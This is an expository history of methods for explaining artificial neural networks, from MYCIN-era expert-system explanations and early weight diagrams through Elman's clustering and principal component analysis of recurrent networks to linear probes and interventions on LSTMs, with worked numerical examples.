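# Explaining artificial neural networks: a history of the methods since the late 1980s

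## What had to be explained, and why

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Its behaviour comes from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Engineers have used such networks to classify sonar echoes, to suggest medical diagnoses and, more recently, to produce text and images. Nobody chooses the numbers inside a trained network, so nobody can tell from the design alone why it gives a particular answer. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists, psychologists and linguists have developed methods for finding out, for quite different purposes. Most of those purposes were already on record by 1995.

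### Units, weights and backpropagation

A layered network has its units in rows. The input layer holds a description of the case, for example a patient's symptoms as ones and zeros, and the output layer holds the answer. Between them are one or more layers of hidden units, whose activity depends on learned weights rather than on the designer's choice. Each connection between units has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a squashing function. In the 1980s this was usually the sigmoid, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer.

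Consider a unit with three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and with output sigmoid(4a + 4b + 4c − 6). All three weights are 4 and the bias is −6. Because the weights are equal, the output depends only on how many inputs are active:

| Active inputs | Total before the sigmoid | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 |

With 0.5 as the dividing line, the unit computes a majority vote.

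Weights like these normally come from training. Backpropagation made it practical to train hidden units, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought the procedure to wide attention. It compares the network's output y with the desired output t, using a measure of error such as E = ½(y − t)². It then calculates how E would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. Hidden units have no desired values, so the procedure calculates a hidden unit's error signal from those of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of their error signals by the connecting weight, adds the products, and scales the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own sigmoid.

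Suppose a trainer wants the example unit to give 0 when only a is active. The output is 0.119, and the derivative of E with respect to a's weight is 0.119 × 0.119 × (1 − 0.119), or about 0.0125. With a step size of 1, the weight falls from 4 to 3.99 and the bias falls by the same amount, while the weights of b and c do not change because their inputs were 0. A trained network is the product of a great many such corrections, and nothing resembling a reason enters the calculation of any of them.

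Rumelhart and colleagues reported that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". In a longer chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, they contrasted this with networks that have only inputs and outputs, which have no internal representation and must rely on the coding the outside world provides. The hidden units were therefore the place to look for anything a network had discovered about its task.

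Rules were hard to read from the weights and biases. Even for the example unit, which is about as legible as a unit can be, a reader has to go through the cases to work out "at least two of three" from its four numbers. Weights can also mislead. If they are changed to 3, 4 and 5 and the bias stays at −6, the output still exceeds 0.5 exactly when two or more inputs are active, so the input with the largest weight has no more influence on the yes-or-no answer than the one with the smallest. Whether an input matters in a given case also depends on the other inputs, not just its weight. Input a can move the output across 0.5 only when exactly one of b and c is active.

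Three binary inputs allow eight cases, which anyone can list, but thirty allow more than a billion. In a network with several hidden layers, most units receive their inputs from other hidden units, which have no names, so a description of one unit refers only to other numbers. Training also often produces a distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, acknowledged that networks had produced highly accurate classifiers in many fields but called what they learn "notoriously difficult to understand".

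### The expert system as the standard of comparison

Around 1988, people who complained that neural networks could not explain themselves were comparing them with expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from if-then rules their builders had gathered by interviewing specialists. The best-known was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that identified the bacteria causing an infection and advised on drugs. One of its rules, in English, is that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical (a coccus), there is strongly suggestive evidence, of strength 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

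*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, described how MYCIN answered questions about its own reasoning. The program built a tree of its goals, recording which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already held, and if the infection had not come from the hospital, the rule would conclude that the organism probably belonged to the enterobacteria. When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the next goal up, which was to identify the organism. The user could also type HOW about any condition in the display. For one condition, MYCIN named the rule that had established it; for another, it replied that the user had supplied the fact in answer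 to question 11. MYCIN could give these explanations without a separate theory of the program because it displayed the same rules it used to reason.

In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so these physicians would accept a fallible program more readily than one that could not explain its decisions. More than half of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, which might have skewed the result, though the ratings of desired abilities did not show the differences between subgroups that appeared elsewhere in the survey. However, a questionnaire cannot show whether explanations help. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) noted that people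 who consulted computers rarely asked for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden human played the computer's part. He suggested that users may not ask for explanations because they do not expect to get them.

What they could get was often poor. Gilbert listed four faults in the early traces:

- Their structure followed the organisation of the rule base, which was seldom the order in which a person would explain the matter.
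- They were long-winded and repetitive, with internal arithmetic included, and a deduction that the program had made twice appeared twice.
- They had the wrong level of detail, so that a user who wanted an overview received a minute account.
- They took no notice of what the user already knew or expected.

He concluded that a trace helped the engineer debugging the rules but was of limited value to most other people, who would need to know the rules already to see the general lesson in it. Questions about why something had *not* happened were even harder to answer. MYCIN recorded why rules failed and could report what had blocked them, but Gilbert argued that any negative result has indefinitely many causes, and a program needs some criterion of relevance to choose among them. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, added that expert systems of the time could not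 clarify an explanation the user had misunderstood or answer a follow-up question in context.

Members of the MYCIN project raised a deeper objection after reusing its explanation facility in GUIDON, a teaching program. They were surprised by how little the facility could help students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* attributed this to the rules, which condense an underlying model of disease into links between findings and conclusions. A user who sees the *Neisseria* rule learns that the program relied on it, but not why it is true.

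A network can also produce a trace. For the example unit with a and b active, the trace is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, and sigmoid(2) = 0.881. It is complete and exact, but it has every fault on Gilbert's list. The expert system at least used conditions that a doctor would recognise. Anyone who wanted a similar trace from a network first had to find such conditions in it, and then faced the problems that had already made the rule trace inadequate.

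### What explanations were for

Towell and Shavlik, who built networks from hand-written rules and then refined them by training, gave two practical reasons for extracting comprehensible rules from the trained networks. Without explanations, it is hard to be confident that a network is reliable on a real problem, and hard to apply what it has learned to a related one. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential. Their survey also gave the young field its list of aims. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, revisited the list for this newer kind of learned classifier and commented on how far the methods had come.

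Explanation for users came first. An explanation lets an expert check a system's internal logic and lets a novice learn something about the problem. Diederich wanted extracted rules to avoid the known failings of rule traces, but admitted that they often did not. Many methods produced large numbers of rules with many conditions each, and these offered "limited or no explanation capability". He also pointed out that extracted rules rarely form chains like MYCIN's. The example unit yields three rules (if a and b, then yes; if a and c, then yes; if b and c, then yes), and when all three inputs are active, all three rules apply at once. The rules give the unit's answers correctly but do not describe any steps by which it reached them.

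Transparency came a close second. Diederich used the term to mean that people can access a system's internal states and interpret them unambiguously, and so can search for regions where it is likely to go wrong. He considered it mandatory before networks could be used in air traffic control, power plants or surgery. Software verification is a stricter requirement, since it takes a proof that the system meets its specification. Rule extraction did not provide that proof, but it could partly "decompile" the network into something an engineer could compare with the specification. Diederich judged this to be about half-way to verification.

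Better generalisation was an aim for people with little or unrepresentative data. Standard tests may not reveal where a network will fail on new cases, but an experienced reader of its rules may foresee the failure or notice a kind of case that the training data hardly covered. Another aim was scientific discovery. Researchers hoped that a network had found a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, and that nobody could learn from its weights until someone put it in readable form. The remaining aim, knowledge acquisition for expert systems, belongs to its time. Interviewing specialists was slow and awkward, and a network trained on past cases might supply the rules instead. By 2008 Diederich mentioned this aim only in passing, as the one that might no longer apply.

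These aims do not all require the same kind of explanation. "Yes if at least two inputs are active" explains the example unit well for a user. It is not enough for verification, because a later unit receives the actual output, and a connection of weight 10 turns the difference between 0.002 and 0.119 into more than 1 in that unit's total. *The truth is in there* (1997), a later paper from the same research programme, distinguished two other things people might want, an account of how a network reached one decision and an account of everything it had learned.

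Cognitive scientists examined the inside of networks to learn about the mind, rather than to justify decisions to a customer or keep a plant safe. Jeffrey Elman trained networks on sequences of words to find out what kind of internal organisation could arise from exposure to language alone, as evidence about how a mind might represent it. Because the network served as a model of the mind, its mistakes could be as informative as its successes. Elman needed a finding that would hold for networks of that kind, whereas an engineer needed an account of the particular network about to go into service. Elman's finding also did not have to be simple enough for a user to follow.

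### The field in 1994

*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994), a short survey from the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon, included both groups and sorted the existing work into four families. The oldest was the study of internal representations, which began alongside backpropagation. In a network that learned to make the opening bid at bridge, researchers found one hidden unit whose input rose and fell with the number of points in the hand, and others that counted the cards in each suit. Baron thought such findings showed that there was knowledge to extract, but he complained that every interpretation depended on the particular problem, so success with bridge gave no procedure for the next one.

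Rule extraction was an attempt at a general procedure for explaining networks, using the if-then rules of expert systems as a common format. Stephen Gallant's 1988 medical network could produce rules for its conclusions, and doctors judged them "reasonable". Gallant offered it as a tool for the engineers who built rule bases, not a replacement for them, because many of the rules it could generate were irrelevant. Baron added that nobody had a good measure of a rule base's quality, and that a traditional expert system lacks the network's ability to handle numerical information. He saw research moving towards fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true.

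The third family dealt with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry their hidden activations forward from step to step. Giles and colleagues trained such networks to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones, then extracted finite automata from them. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. Some of the automata classified unseen strings more accurately than the networks they came from. That is a success if the goal is to discover the grammar behind the strings, but a problem if the goal is to explain the network, because the automaton does not describe the network's behavior on strings that only the automaton classifies correctly.

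Sensitivity analysis, the last of the four, measured how much each output changes when an input changes slightly, without using symbols. Guo and Uhrig applied it to a network that modelled a nuclear power plant, to rank the measurements that most affected the plant's heat rate, a quantity tied to energy loss. The derivative differs from one input pattern to the next, so they averaged it over all patterns to get a single ranking. Baron remarked that they had not compared the result with classical statistical methods. He also cited a test by Hashem on a simple sinusoidal function, in which the network approximated the function better than it approximated the derivatives. Baron's survey has no heading for experiments that remove parts of a network to see what fails. The networks he described returned a class, a bid, a string of symbols or a number, and nobody could yet question a network in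 words.

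## Early readings of hidden units, from weight diagrams to Elman's networks

The first people to look inside networks trained with backpropagation drew the weights as diagrams and studied them by eye. Each weight was drawn as a rectangle, white if positive and black if negative, with its area showing the weight's size. The method works best for hidden units connected directly to the input, because each of their incoming weights comes from an input that can be named.

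### Reading the weights

Rumelhart and colleagues published a complete explanation of one network, which they had trained to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its midpoint. It had six inputs, two hidden units and one output. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign. One pair had weights of 14.2 and −14.2, and the other two pairs had sizes of about 7.2 and 3.6. A symmetrical row therefore adds up to zero at both hidden units, so their negative biases keep them off and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. Because the three sizes are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, each of the eight possible patterns on one half of the row gives a different sum, which only its mirror image on the other half can cancel. The two hidden units have the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row turns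 one of them on, and that unit suppresses the output. This explanation accounts for every weight and all 64 possible inputs.

Their larger example stored two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to turn on the output unit for whoever had that relationship to the person. Each person had a separate input unit, and these 24 units fed six hidden units. The input units for the twelve relationships fed another six, and two further hidden layers led to the output.

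The weight diagram for the six "person" units showed that unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Baron described its weights as opposite for two people in the same place in the two family trees. Unit 2 coded a person's generation, and unit 6 coded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information, because it represented each person by one active unit out of 24. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

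Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 triples, and it completed the remaining four correctly, though four questions are a small test. A commentary on Hinton's paper about the task, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, explains why counting which inputs and outputs occurred together would not have been enough. The network had seen the first person in each held-out question only with other answers, so this method would have favoured the wrong ones.

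To make the weights easier to interpret, Rumelhart and colleagues also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each weight change, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This made the diagram easier to read, and is an early case of changing a network's training to help explain it. Even so, they named only three of the six units, and none in the later hidden layers.

The inputs to Gorman and Sejnowski's (1988) sonar classifier were again easy to interpret, since each was the strength of an echo at one frequency. The network had to decide whether the echo came from a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. According to Baron, the researchers settled on a network with three hidden units and multiplied each input by its weight to see how a particular echo affected a particular unit. The weights for the highest and lowest frequencies were negative, and bands of positive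 and negative weights alternated in between.

This arrangement responds to sharp peaks. If three neighbouring frequencies have weights −1, 2 and −1, an echo of strength 0.5 at all three adds nothing (−0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 0), whereas a peak of strength 1 at the middle frequency alone adds 2. Cylinder echoes generally covered a wide band of frequencies and left the hidden units almost inactive, so the output layer's bias produced the answer "cylinder". Rock echoes were generally narrow, and even a weak response from any one hidden unit was enough for "rock". The three units were most sensitive to different central frequencies, so a peak could produce the answer "rock" wherever it fell.

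That account is simple enough to give to a sonar operator, but the network also correctly classified some rock echoes that were wide. It recognized these by the exact positions of peaks and dips in the signal, which its positive and negative weights matched. The account therefore explained only the typical echoes, although an operator would most want an explanation for the unusual ones.

### Comparing patterns of activation

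Reading weights one unit at a time became impractical in larger networks with distributed representations. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) built such a network, NETtalk, to convert English spelling into speech sounds. They used hierarchical clustering to compare whole patterns of hidden activation. The procedure treats each pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. It joins the two closest points, then keeps joining the closest points or groups until everything belongs to one tree.

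Suppose a network has two hidden units, and three inputs produce the patterns (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). Hierarchical clustering joins the first two patterns first, because they are only 0.14 apart. The third is more than 0.8 from either of them and joins last. This method doesn't require knowing what either unit means. For NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden-unit patterns for each letter-sound pair and clustered the averages. The resulting tree separated vowels from consonants.

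Clustering treats a large difference in activation as important, whether or not it affects the output. For example, hidden unit A's activation might range from 0.1 to 0.9 with an outgoing weight of 0.01, while unit B's ranges only from 0.4 to 0.5 with an outgoing weight of 20. Unit A dominates the distances between patterns, yet its whole range changes the output unit's total by 0.008, while B's changes it by 2. Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) dealt with this by multiplying each hidden unit's activation by its outgoing weight and analysing the products. However, a contribution's effect on the output still depends on the rest of the output unit's total. Adding 2 to a total near zero changes a sigmoid's output a great deal, but adding 2 to a total of 10 hardly changes it.

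### Elman's tree of words

Elman's simple recurrent network made hidden patterns harder to interpret, because they depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. At each step the network copies its hidden activations into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next input. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) begins with a network small enough to read directly. It had two hidden units and received a stream of zeros and ones in which every third bit was 1 if the previous two differed and 0 if they matched. After the network was trained to predict the next bit, one hidden unit was highly active when successive bits were the same and the other when they alternated. Networks that receive both bits at once solve the problem differently, so even this solution could not have been assumed in advance.

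For his best-known experiment, Elman wrote a program that produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". The program used 29 words, sorted into classes such as humans, food and verbs of destruction, and templates that determined which classes could follow one another. Elman joined the sentences into a single stream of 27,354 words. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made "cat" more like "dog" than like "smash". He trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in the stream.

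Several words could usually come next, so no network could have predicted every word. Elman therefore compared the outputs with the proportions in which each word followed a given beginning in the corpus. After six passes through the stream, the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean that they were exactly proportional. He then froze the weights, ran the whole stream through the network once more and saved the 150 hidden activations at every word. He averaged the patterns that each of the 29 words had produced and clustered the 29 averages.

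The tree had two main branches, verbs and nouns. Verbs divided into those that always, sometimes or never took an object. Nouns divided into animate and inanimate. Humans separated from animals, and large animals from small ones, while food and breakable things formed their own groups. "Dragon", "lion" and "monster" sat together, which fits the templates, since these produced sentences in which they ate people or smashed plates.

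Elman acknowledged that the network had no information about dragons or plates beyond word order, and he repeated a colleague's comparison with learning a language by listening to the radio. He claimed that word order alone carried enough information for a network to form these categories without anyone building them in.

To show how much a word's pattern depended on its context, Elman invented the word "zog". He gave it an input code that the network had never received, put it wherever "man" would have occurred, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the frozen network. In the new tree, "zog" took the place of "man". Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position. But if "zog" used an input unit that had always been 0 in training, backpropagation had never changed that unit's weights, so the network had learned nothing about the word itself and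 its place in the tree came from the words before it.

Elman reported in a footnote a related problem that Tony Plate had raised. Words of the same category follow the same kinds of words. If hidden patterns depend on the preceding words, then averaging them over all the contexts of "boy" will give a result similar to averaging them over all those of "girl", and this could happen without any learning. Plate suggested clustering the patterns for individual occurrences to see whether those of one word stayed closer to each other than to those of other words.

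Elman did so with all of the more than 27,000 patterns. He reported that the large tree had the same structure as the small one, with each word's branch dividing further into its separate occurrences and no occurrence in another word's branch. Within these branches, with some exceptions, "boy" at the start of a sentence formed one group and "boy" at the end another, and "girl" divided in the same way. The network thus had a different pattern for each use of a word, but each was still recognisable as a pattern for that word.

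This ruled out the possibility that averaging had hidden a mixture of words, but it did not show that training had produced the tree. Every occurrence of "boy" activates the same input unit, which by itself tends to cluster those occurrences, even with random weights. The higher branches, which separate nouns from verbs, could still partly reflect shared contexts. A tree from the same network before training would have helped show whether training was responsible, but Elman did not report one.

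### Grammar as movement

"Window" is a noun wherever it appears, but its grammatical role depends on its position. It is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke". In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman asked whether a network's hidden patterns could also represent such relations. The vocabulary had 23 items, including "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, even when a relative clause separated them, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats".

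In Elman's pilot work, a network given the full mixture of sentences from the start failed to learn the task. He therefore trained the main network, which had 70 hidden units, in four stages. The proportion of sentences containing relative clauses rose from none to 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent. Each stage used 10,000 sentences, presented five times. On new sentences, the average cosine between the network's outputs and the correct probabilities was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", it most strongly predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" rather than "Mary". It gave less weight to an object of "chases", because "boys" already filled that role.

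To find out how it kept track of "boys", Elman needed something other than clustering, which shows which states are alike but not how the network moves from one to the next. He could not draw a space of 70 dimensions. Nor could he go through the units one at a time, because in a distributed representation the distinctions that matter need not line up with single units. A small invented example shows the difficulty. Four sentences, two with singular subjects and two with plural ones, produce these activations in two hidden units:

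| Subject | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Singular | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Plural | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Plural | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

No dividing line on either unit separates singular from plural, but their sum does so perfectly.

Principal component analysis finds such combinations. It subtracts each unit's average activation (0.5 for both units here) and calculates a covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. Each unit has a variance of 0.065, and the covariance is −0.06 because one unit tends to be high when the other is low. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new axes, at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. The difference between the units has an eigenvalue of 0.125, or 96 per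 cent of the variance, which makes it the first principal component. Their sum, with an eigenvalue of 0.005, is the second. Here the second component carries grammatical number, so a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its usefulness.

Elman calculated 70 components for his network and traced a path for each sentence by plotting the network's position along selected components at each word. The second component showed whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths differed at the first noun and came together after the verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training, the paths stayed apart through "who boys chase" and met at the main verb.

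Other components showed other parts of the grammar. In the plane of components 1 and 3, subjects and objects lay in different regions, and verbs were positioned according to whether they required, allowed or excluded an object. In the plane of components 1 and 11, a relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause but shifted to one side, and each further level of embedding shifted the path again.

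The record became unreliable after about three levels of embedding. This mattered most in sentences with one clause in the middle of another, where the network had to make a verb agree with an earlier subject. Sentences like "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy" were less affected, because what comes next doesn't depend on the depth. People also have trouble with sentences like "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", so the limit suited a model of human language use. Elman had argued that a model of language should have gradual limits rather than a fixed number of slots.

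Elman also wrote that when people describe a network as having learned "implicit" rules, they are often describing their own failure to understand the mechanism. He hoped that principal component analysis, contribution analysis and similar techniques would supply a new notation for the rules that networks follow. His own use of principal component analysis depended a good deal on judgement. He picked components by examining the paths, and 70 components give 2,415 possible pairs to plot. He stated that the pattern for relative clauses held for all sentences of the same form, but did not measure how often a similar picture might turn up by chance. Later researchers trained probes to search for a named property directly, and used sparse autoencoders to find directions that variance alone might miss.

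### Whether the clusters showed what the network had learned

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment with a grammar taken from his paper and the same number of hidden units. Their network predicted less accurately, with an error of 0.2 compared with his 0.05. They suggested that using one input unit per word might explain the difference, although Elman had described a similar coding. When they averaged the hidden patterns by current word, as he had, the resulting tree was less tidy than his and separated nouns and verbs poorly.

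They then tried other ways of grouping the same activations. Averaging them by the word the network was supposed to predict gave much better clusters, which separated nouns from verbs and clearly distinguished the different kinds of noun. Clustering the change in the hidden pattern that each word caused worked about as well. An investigator could therefore get a poor tree or a good one from the same network, depending on how they averaged the activations.

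In their most important test, Chater and Conkey did not use the network. For each word in the corpus, they calculated how often every other word came next, then clustered these lists of probabilities. The resulting tree closely resembled the one they had obtained from hidden patterns averaged by current word, though it could be produced by counting words in the sentences, without backpropagation or hidden units. They reported that the other two kinds of tree had similar counterparts in the statistics, and concluded that the structure of the data, rather than the type of network, limited how good the clusters could be.

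The match does little harm to Elman's claim about word order, since a table of counts is further evidence for it. Chater and Conkey took the match to mean that the network had picked up the relevant statistics. It is a bigger problem for using a tree to explain a particular network. If the data alone can produce the same tree, we learn little about how that network makes its predictions from finding the tree in its hidden layer.

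A network's design can contribute to clusters in its hidden states before any learning takes place. John Kolen had used this fact to argue against treating clusters as states that a network had discovered, which mattered especially to researchers who turned clusters into automata. *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, explained where the early clusters come from. Researchers usually start training with small random weights. In a recurrent network with sigmoid units and small enough weights, applying the same input symbol to two different hidden states multiplies the distance between them by at most C, a factor below 1. After r shared symbols, the distance is at most C^r times what it was. If C is 0.5, five shared symbols reduce it to 1/32 of its original size or less. Sequences that end in the same symbols therefore lead to nearly the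 same hidden state, so even an untrained network groups its inputs by their last few symbols.

Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful this sorting was. They divided the hidden states of an untrained network into groups, counted which symbol followed each group in the training sequence, and used the counts to predict a new sequence. Their score was 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for guessing evenly among the four symbols. On a sequence recorded from a chaotic laser, the untrained network's clusters scored 0.17, and full training improved the result only to 0.14. Training helped much more on an artificial language with nested structure, where the untrained clusters scored 0.68, the trained network scored 0.52, and the best possible score was about 0.48. They recommended always comparing a trained network with the same network before training, and with simple models that predict from the last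 few symbols.

By that standard, Elman's 1991 result looks stronger than his tree of words. In an untrained network, the difference between "boy" and "boys" should shrink with each word of "who boys chase", which both sentences share. In his trained network, the paths stayed apart during those words and then met at the main verb, even though the verb differed between the two sentences. Recent history alone probably would not produce that pattern. The network also predicted the verb correctly, which is independent evidence that it retained the subject's number in some form.

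Elman's analysis does not show that the network used the second component to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Elman noticed that the hidden patterns contained distinctions the task did not require. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the network could have treated both relative clauses identically without making its predictions any worse, but the hidden patterns followed a different path for each clause. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had likewise reported that the hidden patterns of such a network held information about the whole path it had taken through a grammar. Elman cited later work by the same group in which some of that information played no part in the task. A cluster or a component can therefore be real and still make no difference to the output. To find out whether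 the second component mattered, Elman would have had to change the network's position along it in mid-sentence and see whether the predicted verb changed from singular to plural. That intervention would have been closer to the damage experiments of the time than to anything in his two papers.

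## Reading internal representations with probes and sparse dictionaries

Elman found the component that carried grammatical number by looking through plots until he saw a pattern. In the 2010s, researchers instead chose a property in advance, such as whether the subject was plural, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the network's activations. The probe's accuracy on new sentences gave them a measurement that anyone could check.

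Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, plotted the activity of a network with only 15 hidden units and found a few units that seemed to follow something meaningful. They gave up on plots because nobody could inspect thousands of examples this way, and because the plots missed anything spread over several units.

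### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a probe takes the activation vector h of one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b). W contains a row of weights for each possible answer, b contains a bias for each, and the softmax function turns the resulting totals into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b while the network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

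In the four invented sentences from the discussion of Elman's work, the direction that separated singular from plural carried only 4 per cent of the variance. Unlike principal component analysis, a probe is trained on the correct labels, so it can find that direction however little the activations vary along it. With two possible answers, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. The probe sigmoid(40 × unit 1 + 40 × unit 2 − 40) gives 0.018 for both singular sentences and 0.982 for both plural ones.

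The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful enough classifier could do as well on the raw input as on any hidden layer. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. The layers differ in how easily that information can be used. Since the network's last step is a linear classifier, a linear probe measures how close a layer's output is to a form that step can use. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error fell from 94 per cent at the first of 16 points to 31 per cent at the last, and rose only once, by one percentage point.

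Training the network accounts for only part of a probe's success. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent before any training. Studies using probes therefore need to compare trained networks with untrained ones, as Tiňo and colleagues recommended for clusters. Alain and Bengio do not seem to have taken the idea from connectionism, since the oldest study in their review of related work dates from 2011.

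### A return to subject-verb agreement

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg took up Elman's question with real text. They gave a network about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, each cut off before a present-tense verb, and had it predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the keys to the cabinet", the verb should be plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen and colleagues called such a noun an attractor.

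Their network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps from one word to the next. It had 50 hidden units and made errors in 0.83 per cent of cases. But most of the sentences were easy. A version that received only the common nouns, without the words that show how they fit together, made errors in just 4.2 per cent. With four attractors before the verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6 per cent and the noun-only versions' to 84 per cent. A simple recurrent network like Elman's made about twice as many errors as the LSTM.

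These networks had been trained directly on the number of the verb. When Linzen and colleagues instead trained an LSTM to predict the next word, as Elman had, it chose the wrong verb form in 6.78 per cent of cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A much larger language model from Google was wrong in 28.5 per cent of cases with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn this kind of grammar, which weakened the case for Elman's programme. Later work contradicted this conclusion. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports that Gulordava and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs only to predict words and obtained high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

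That result showed what such a network could do, but not how. Hupkes and colleagues had already developed diagnostic classification to investigate how networks carry out a task. The investigator writes down a procedure the network might be following, works out which values it would have to store at each step, and trains a probe to predict those values from the hidden activations.

They tried it on a recurrent network that solved sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time. A network that works out each bracket separately should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, after reading the 3. One that keeps a running total for the whole sum should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals and only 0.52 with the bracket values. The network therefore seemed to keep something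 like a running total, but this description is only approximate. The match was poor for sums whose brackets nested to the right, and the predicted totals changed gradually where the true totals jumped.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to agreement in the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. The probes predicted at every word whether the main verb would be singular or plural. Probes on the second layer's hidden activations were right 90 per cent of the time in sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, but only 62 per cent of the time where it gave the wrong form the higher probability.

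They also trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked fairly well on one another's positions. The LSTM apparently stored number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. In the sentences it got wrong, number was already poorly encoded at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, though an investigator who looked only at the final verb could easily have blamed the attractor.

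Giulianelli and colleagues then ran an experiment close to the one missing from Elman's 1991 paper. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject, calculated which small change to its activations would move the probe's prediction towards the correct answer, made the change, and let the LSTM continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original test sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense versions of them. This did not make the LSTM a better model, because the researchers needed the correct answer to calculate the change. But the improvement is good evidence that the directions the probes had found affected the choice of verb.

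These papers differ in how much they credit Elman. Linzen and colleagues cite his work of 1990, 1991 and 1993, and describe his experiment with relative clauses as an earlier test of the same ability. Hupkes and colleagues cite the 1990 paper for the simple recurrent network, not for their method. Giulianelli and colleagues do not cite Elman. They credit the probes to Hupkes and colleagues, and cite a neuroscience paper by King and Dehaene for the idea of testing each probe at every position.

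### What a successful probe shows

A property that a probe finds may, like Elman's components, make no difference to the network's output. If one hidden unit copied the subject's number but all its outgoing weights were zero, a probe would still predict number from it without error. Only an intervention like that of Giulianelli and colleagues can show that a network uses what a probe finds.

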